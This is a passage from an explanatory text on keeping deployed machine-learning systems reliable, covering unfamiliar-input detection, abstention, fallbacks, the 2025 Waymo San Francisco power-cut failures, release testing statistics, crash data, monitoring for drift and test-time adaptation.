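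For example, suppose a reading of 0 can come from a working sensor or an unplugged one. The best rule flags readings of 0 if unplugged sensors are common and accepts them if unplugged sensors are very rare. The training data come only from working sensors, so they look the same in both situations, and no method can pick the right rule in both.

The difficulty disappears if unfamiliar inputs never look like familiar ones and the detector can represent the boundary between them. The best rule is then to accept inputs in the familiar region and flag all others, and the detector can learn this rule from familiar examples alone. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. But overlap is a real problem for a car's camera, as when the low moon was mistaken for a traffic light.

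Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough for every possible source of data, while non-uniform learnability lets the number vary with the source. Several cases that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly. However, a developer who doesn't know the source of the data can't tell when they have collected enough examples.

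### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms in this calculation, or 1.9%, are correct. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. This detector is also far better than softmax confidence was on the benchmark. With softmax confidence's false alarm rate of 48.2%, only about 0.2% of alarms would be correct, and the system would flag nearly half of all inputs.

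A stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If only 0.1% of familiar inputs set off an alarm, there are about 100 false alarms instead of 4,995. But if the detector then catches 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, it misses the other 40, and 38% of its alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. On a car's first day in a new city, perhaps a tenth of its inputs are unfamiliar, and 68% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

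Whether 53 false alarms for every correct one is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. A car could slow down slightly each time without much harm, but a radiologist who has to re-examine a scan each time will probably start ignoring the alarms.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers. Suppose the bearing system abstains whenever a reading is within a certain distance of its threshold at 0. The table gives the calculated results for the good sensor and the noisy one.

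| Abstains within | Good sensor: coverage | Good sensor: error | Noisy sensor: coverage | Noisy sensor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 15.9% | 100% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 8.8% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 4.4% | 65.9% | 24.1% |
| 1.5 | 31.5% | 2.0% | 50.7% | 20.8% |

With the good sensor, engineers can compare costs to decide how close to the threshold a reading must be for the system to abstain. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a manual check, and the check is always right, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%, which happens when the reading is within 1.1 of the threshold.

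This rule fails with the noisy sensor. The noise spreads the readings out, so fewer fall near the threshold. A system that abstains within 1 of the threshold therefore answers more often than before (65.9% of cases instead of 52.3%), although its answers are wrong more than five times as often. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the rule when the sensor changes. If they monitored only the share of abstentions, the system would seem to have improved.

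### Choosing a response

Once a system has flagged an input as unfamiliar, it needs a way to respond. The right response depends on how much time there is and on what happens if the system does nothing.

| Response | Example of a suitable use | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input and request another | A blurred scan while the patient is still in the room | The next input has the same fault |
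| Ask a person | An unusual insurance claim | Time is short, or too many requests arrive at once |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A drone that hovers when its route planner fails | The simpler controller depends on the same faulty sensor |
| Stop | A factory robot behind a fence | The system blocks others, or must keep running to be safe |

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a complex one during use and automatically hands control to a fallback when a stated condition fails. Even if the learned controller is too complicated to verify, engineers can prove that the monitor and the fallback keep the system safe under stated assumptions.

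The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the fallback for a car travelling at 50 km/h is to brake at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The car covers 4 metres during the delay and 16 while braking, so the monitor must take over when a pedestrian is at least 20 metres away. If it waits until 15 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, even though the braking program works as designed. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 36 metres, so a safety proof that assumes a dry road no longer applies. The monitor also needs a separate way to detect the pedestrian, such as radar, because otherwise both the controller and the monitor fail to respond when the camera misses the pedestrian.

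Stopping can be unsafe, particularly when several systems stop together. *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which warned that the four main generator control units of a Boeing 787 could enter a failsafe mode at the same time after 248 days of continuous power. The aircraft would then lose all its AC power, whatever the phase of flight. One unit can shut down safely if the other three keep working, but the same fault affected all four.

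### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

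Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. A car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

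Problems arose when many cars needed help at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects, and the timeline below combines the agency's account with Waymo's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
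| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| After 5:14 pm | A disabled Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

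Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo warns that the count includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

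These totals understate the effect on emergency services. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A Waymo car also blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

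CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. A simple model with invented figures shows how such a team can suddenly fall behind. Suppose the team can answer 100 requests a minute from the area of a power cut, and each car drives for 5 minutes between requests.

| Cars in the area | Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | Average wait |
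|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | Short |
| 800 | 160 | 3 minutes |
| 1,600 | 320 | 11 minutes |

With 800 cars and 100 answers a minute, each car gets an answer every 8 minutes on average, so it drives for 5 minutes and waits for 3. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark signal, but it fails as a fallback for a fleet, because a power cut makes every car request confirmation at the same time and each waiting car adds to the congestion.

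Accounts differ on whether lost connections were also a cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News writes that cars lost contact with their base when 5G failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. Both may have contributed, since a car can send a request before it loses its signal. Extra staff would shorten a queue of requests but couldn't help a car with no connection.

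Waymo told the commission that the circumstances had been a novel challenge. The city argues that such events are foreseeable, since San Francisco has long planned for earthquakes and widespread power cuts. Although the scale of the December failure was new to Waymo, the city says the weakness of the company's hotline had been apparent six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

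### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there need less confirmation. The second change deals with the cause of the queue, but only during power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. A blackout marker would not have helped, because the traffic lights were not the problem.

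Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require a company that mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to report immobilised vehicles. Local officials can now close an emergency area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to order their cars out. The 30-second requirement addresses the unanswered hotline, but the order to leave an area still has to reach the car, so a cellular network failure could block it.

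Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that another new rule penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That may encourage companies to employ more remote staff, but a fire can spread through a building in much less than 30 minutes. Senator Cortese's office says in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that a further bill would make companies tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure.

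Regulators can also narrow a system's operating conditions after it fails. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has barred Waymo from freeways because its cars drove through construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports.

### Whether a person can take over in time

Handing control to a human works only if the system raises an alarm, which it doesn't do when it fails silently. *Robust AI* describes a fatal crash in May 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was supposed to supervise the system but was reportedly distracted and did not intervene.

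Even a prompt alarm may leave too little time. At 50 km/h, a car 50 metres from a crossing will reach it in 3.6 seconds. Calculated from the dry-road braking described above, the driver has to start braking within 2.4 seconds to stop before the crossing. That may be enough for someone who is already watching the road, but not for someone who has to look up from a phone and work out what is wrong. A remote worker has the same time limit and sees the road only through the car's cameras. Urgent braking therefore has to be automatic.

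People are more useful once the car has slowed or stopped and they can decide whether it can cross a dark junction or drive around a fallen tree. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, also in Cyprus Mail's report, wants US federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the simple model above, a company would need 60% more capacity to keep 800 cars from queuing, and most of it would be idle on ordinary days.

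A car also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. Whatever the rules allowed, a car that gets no reply within, say, 30 seconds could move to the nearest clear kerb, where it would be less likely to block an ambulance.

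## Deciding on release and monitoring the system in use

A fallback limits the harm when a system fails, but developers still have to decide whether failures are rare enough for release. A test without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of trials.

### What a clean test shows

Let p be the probability that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

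(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, they would expect three failures and would have only a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none.

The crossing camera had to detect 99.5% of pedestrians in clear weather. Showing this takes 3/0.005 = 600 clean trials in clear weather, or about 950 if the camera misses one pedestrian. (These figures, and the later ones about cameras, scans, bearings and purchases, are arithmetic.)

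The rule gives false assurance in several situations:

- **The trials depend on each other.** 3,000 video frames of 30 pedestrians are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 clean trials support only a limit of about 10%.
- **The trials don't represent use.** If all 3,000 trials took place by day, a tenth of real crossings happen at night and the camera misses 5% of pedestrians then, the overall miss rate is at least 0.5%.
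- **The developers keep trying.** If they test twenty versions whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, they can expect one to pass by luck.
- **The system changes.** The limit applies to the version they tested, and an update may introduce new faults.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars cause no more, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

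More demanding questions take far longer, as Kalra and Paddock calculate:

| What the test must establish with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

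*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's figures in the billions rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It also matters little for the larger figures in the table, because each corresponds to almost 100 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be fairly accurate.

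Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before release. They recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence arrives.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have since driven almost that far. In a statement of 24 September 2026, Waymo says they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. It gives no separate number for fatal crashes, so we can't tell from the statement whether the cars would pass RAND's test.

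*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the best independent check, though it covers an earlier period. It uses crash reports that US regulators required from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave many crashes unreported. The team therefore judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard. Those that met it included 64 involving driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

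| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo car hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is strong even though it depends on the team's judgement. The team would have had to overlook about 139 reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to match the human one. The result for cyclists is too uncertain to interpret because it is based on three crashes.

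There were no fatal crashes, but 50 million miles is too few to show whether the fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on Teoh and colleagues' figures. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

Teoh and colleagues also note that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. They add that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't prove that a car drives as well as a careful person. A crash rate also leaves out other failures, such as the stalled cars that blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power cut.

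Results vary by city too. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). By March 2026, Waymo had logged 80.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even if there had been no deaths in Atlanta, the rule of three would support only an upper limit of about 56 deaths per 100 million miles there, some 50 times RAND's benchmark.

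Waymo's miles also come from many versions of the software. The total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, one version would have to run unchanged for more than 16 months to complete RAND's test.

### Assurance cases

Since no single number is enough, developers combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and a safety case is one kind. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions for each. One for the crossing camera could look like this:

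| Claim | Evidence | Limit or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects pedestrians reliably enough | Tests in each range of visibility, by day and night | Town streets with a limit of 50 km/h |
| It recognises when its detections are unreliable | Tests on unfamiliar scenes that outsiders chose | False alarms are rare enough not to cause dangerous braking |
| The car can stop safely without the camera | Braking tests with the camera switched off | The radar still works, and the monitor allows for wet roads |
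| The company will notice if performance declines | A trial of the monitoring system | Correct answers for a sample of cases arrive within a month |

The last column matters because evidence can be sound while an assumption fails. Waymo's cars had handled smaller power cuts, but this supported a claim about a large one only if remote staff could still answer promptly.

Waymo's safety case addresses architectural, behavioural and in-service operational hazards (Waymo, 2023). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company chooses its acceptance criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the release decision as an assessment of the remaining risk. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), this assessment uses twelve criteria, including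 known risks and the monitoring meant to catch new ones.

A safety case is easier to examine than a claim of safety alone, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. Two companies could therefore present equally complete cases with very different thresholds for acceptable risk. The company that wants to launch also selects the evidence, so outside reviewers need access to failed tests as well as successful ones.

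### Staged release

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. Releasing a system in stages lets developers check such predictions while few people are exposed to a mistake.

When Waymo enters a new city, it usually starts with a specialist on board its cars, then carries employees without a specialist, and then members of the public. In Houston, it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and carried more than 100,000 riders before opening it to everyone on 20 August.

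A program that will read 100,000 scans a year might, unknown to its developers, make a harmful error on 1% of them. Releasing it everywhere at once would lead to about 1,000 such errors in the first year. If the program first reads 300 scans that a radiologist also reads independently, there is a 95% chance that it makes at least one error among them, which the radiologist can catch before it harms a patient.

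Early stages can still miss problems. Employees may ride at different times and to different places from the public, and a summer trial doesn't test snow. Some failures appear only when many cars are in use. A trial with 50 cars would probably not have revealed the queue for remote assistance that formed in the San Francisco power cut. The company could have found this problem by simulating requests from the whole fleet at once.

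### What to log and compare

Monitoring continues the release test with real cases. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as a check on whether performance meets the metrics used for the approval. Operators therefore need to log the quantities they used to decide on release. For each case, they should record the input or a summary of it, the answer, the model's confidence, the software version, any fallback used and, when it becomes known, the correct answer.

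They also need to record how much people use the system, so that they can calculate a failure rate from the number of failures. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to record who or what was driving immediately before each crash.

Operators can compare recent inputs and outputs with those from the release test. For the bearing sensor, they could track the average reading, the spread of the readings and the share of bearings that the rule classifies as worn.

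| Change | Average reading | Standard deviation of all readings | Share called worn | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 50% | 15.9% |
| Added noise of variance 3 | 0 | 2.24 | 50% | 30.9% |
| Every reading 1 too high | 1 | 1.41 | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Worn bearings rise to 80% of cases | 0.6 | 1.28 | 70.5% | 15.9% |

Added noise nearly doubles the error but changes neither the average reading nor the share of bearings classified as worn. An increase in the number of worn bearings changes all three monitored quantities but does not change the error. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the error has risen.

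The number of readings determines how small a change operators can detect. The average of 200 readings typically varies by about 0.1 through chance, so they could set the alarm at 0.3. With 20,000 readings, the average varies by only about 0.01, so they could set it at 0.03. But even a shift of 0.1 raises the error only from 15.9% to 16.0%, so the more sensitive alarm would mostly waste their time. Operators should set the alarm based on how large a change does harm. They should also allow for the number of tests they run, because 50 daily tests with a false alarm rate of 5% produce 2.5 false alarms a day on average.

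### When the inputs look the same

Some changes do not show up in the inputs. For example, a bank might flag online purchases from new devices and accept those from devices the customer has used before. Criminals switch from using their own phones to hijacking customers' phones, while enough honest customers buy new phones to keep the share of purchases from new devices at 10%.

| Device | Purchases | Fraudulent before | Fraudulent after |
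|---|---|---|---|
| New (flagged) | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Known (accepted) | 90,000 | 90 | 540 |

The bank used to catch 500 of 590 frauds, or 85%, and now catches 50 of 590, or 8%. The mix of inputs, the number of purchases the model flags and the total number of frauds are all unchanged. Only the relation between device and fraud has shifted, and the bank can't detect this without knowing which purchases were fraudulent.

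Such labels often arrive late. Customers may not report a fraud until they read their monthly statement. If the bank handles 100,000 purchases a month and waits two months for reports, it misses about 900 more frauds than before in that time. The delays are longer in road safety. IIHS published its study in July 2026 with data that ended in December 2024. By the time of publication, Waymo's cars had driven more than five times the distance studied. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the present system of data collection doesn't allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

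Auditing a random sample shortens the delay. The bank could call 1,000 customers a month about purchases that the model had accepted. It would find one fraud on average before the change and six after it. An alarm set at four or more frauds would go off by chance in about 2% of normal months and detect the change in its first month 85% of the time. If the bank investigated only flagged purchases, it would find fewer cases and might think fraud had fallen.

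### Recalibrating, retraining and adapting

Once operators know what has changed, they can choose the smallest repair that deals with it.

| Repair | What changes | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The threshold or the stated confidence | A modest sample of labelled cases | The model's scores no longer separate the classes |
| Retraining | Most or all of the model | Many new labelled cases and a full retest | New data leave out older conditions that may return |
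| Test-time adaptation | Part of the model, or a small model beside it | Unlabelled inputs and extra computation | The model starts from answers that are mostly wrong |

Recalibration is enough for the slipped bearing sensor but not for the noisy one. It would also do little for the bank, because known devices are now slightly riskier than new ones and the device no longer separates fraud from honest purchases. The bank needs to retrain its model with other information, such as the delivery address.

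When a sensor is replaced, developers can correct the new sensor's output instead of changing the model. Von Stein's PreFixer automatically creates a transformation that compensates for differences between the old and new sensors' data.

### How adaptation can reinforce errors

Test-time adaptation is attractive because it needs no labels. One common method, entropy minimisation, uses the model's own uncertainty as a substitute:

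1. The model classifies a batch of new inputs and gives each class a probability.
2. The software calculates the entropy of each prediction, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for active sensing.
3. It works out which small change to the model's parameters would lower the average entropy most, and makes that change. Developers usually let it alter only a few parameters.
4. It repeats the process with the same batch or the next one.

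Making a model more certain of its answers can make it more accurate, because a good boundary between classes often lies where there are few inputs. However, this process doesn't include any check that the answers are right.

A more precise bearing sensor illustrates both outcomes. Its readings average −1 for healthy bearings and +1 for worn ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the software may adjust only the threshold between them, which starts at 0. If every reading rises by 0.6, the error increases from 2.3% to 10.6%. Healthy bearings now average −0.4, so most of their readings are still below the threshold. The software is least certain about readings near the threshold, and it reduces their number by moving the threshold up into the gap between the two classes, which returns the error to 2.3%.

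If the readings slip by 1.2 instead, healthy bearings average 0.2 and the rule classifies most of them as worn. The software can then make the predictions more certain by moving the threshold down, away from the readings. The error rises from 32.8% towards 50% as the rule approaches classifying every bearing as worn. The original, less precise sensor fails in the same way after a slip of 1, because its readings for healthy and worn bearings overlap too much to leave a gap.

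A network can also lower its entropy by multiplying all its raw scores by the same number, which makes it more confident without changing its answers.

### Adapting to one picture at a time

*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents LQN, a method that avoids a build-up of errors from one picture to the next. LQN leaves the large model unchanged. For each picture, it trains a small network from scratch to imitate the large model's internal description of different parts of that picture. It also trains the small network to give consistent descriptions when one of its inputs, an arbitrary starting position, varies. The small network then classifies the picture, and LQN resets it before the next one.

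The team tested LQN on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four shifted sets: difficult photographs, newly collected ones, artistic renditions and sketches. TPS was the best earlier method in the comparison.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Average of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Smaller CLIP with TPS | 70.1% | 63.7% |
| Smaller CLIP with LQN | 73.1% | 66.9% |
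| Larger CLIP | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Larger CLIP with LQN | 80.5% | 77.3% |

The gains are substantial, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also improved. But a larger CLIP without adaptation still beat the smaller one with it. LQN also needs about eight times as much computation per picture as the smaller CLIP alone, though only an eighth as much as an older method that processes 64 versions of each picture. None of the four sets covers sensor noise or fog, so these results don't show that LQN would help a camera in bad weather.

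The second objective, which acts as a safeguard during adaptation, was essential. On food photographs, the smaller CLIP alone scored 83.7% and LQN scored 89.2%. A version of LQN that only imitated CLIP scored 71.8%, so adapting without the safeguard was worse than not adapting. Modi and colleagues attribute this to blind reliance on the large model.

### Learning in use or staying fixed

Some of RAND's experts wanted systems to keep learning while in use because designers can't anticipate all noise. But each lasting change produces a system that nobody has tested. If a factory can check 100 bearings by hand a day, it needs a month to collect 3,000 trials, so a model that updates itself every night would never have that many trials of its current version.

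Resetting the system after each case, as LQN does, avoids part of this problem. The system's response to one picture then doesn't depend on the pictures before it, so developers can test the whole procedure, including the adaptation, before release. The drawback is that the system retains nothing it learned from earlier pictures, even after a month of fog.

Operators can keep much of the benefit of learning by collecting data continuously but releasing updates only at intervals. Before each release, they run the new version alongside the old one on the same cases, without acting on the new version's answers. If the new version corrects 120 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 40 new ones, it is better on average, but somebody should examine the 40 new errors because they may all involve children at crossings. The operators should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

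This process is too slow for conditions that change within hours, such as dirt on a lens. In these cases, adaptation is easier to justify if developers restrict it to a few parameters, limit how far these can move and test the system at those limits.

### When to restrict or withdraw a system

Operators should write down the conditions for withdrawal before release, when they have less reason to excuse a bad result. These are reasonable criteria:

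| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Failures exceed the stated limit in one condition, such as night | Stop using the system in that condition |
| An update introduces new errors | Return to the previous version |
| Inputs change and nobody knows why | Use the fallback until an audit finds the cause |
| The fallback fails, or a serious fault could recur anywhere | Withdraw the system until a retest succeeds |
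| Labels or audits stop arriving | Narrow the use to what operators can still check |

Statistics can help with the first criterion. If the claimed limit is 0.1%, a system exactly at that limit would average 10 failures in 10,000 cases. It would have 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 20 failures would be good evidence that the claim is wrong.

Waiting for so many cases is unacceptable when the harm is severe. Teoh and colleagues describe how single crashes led to the end of two driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. One crash provides little evidence about a fleet's crash rate, but it can reveal a fault that every car shares.

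Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. If Waymo's cars really crash 68% less often than human drivers, taking them all off the road would probably cause more crashes, because passengers would switch to ordinary cars. A narrower response is better when operators understand the fault. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reports that the company recalled and changed its software after its cars ignored the stop signs on school buses.

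Operators can withdraw a system only if something can take its place. A hospital that no longer employs enough radiologists to read its scans may have to keep using a program it knows is failing.
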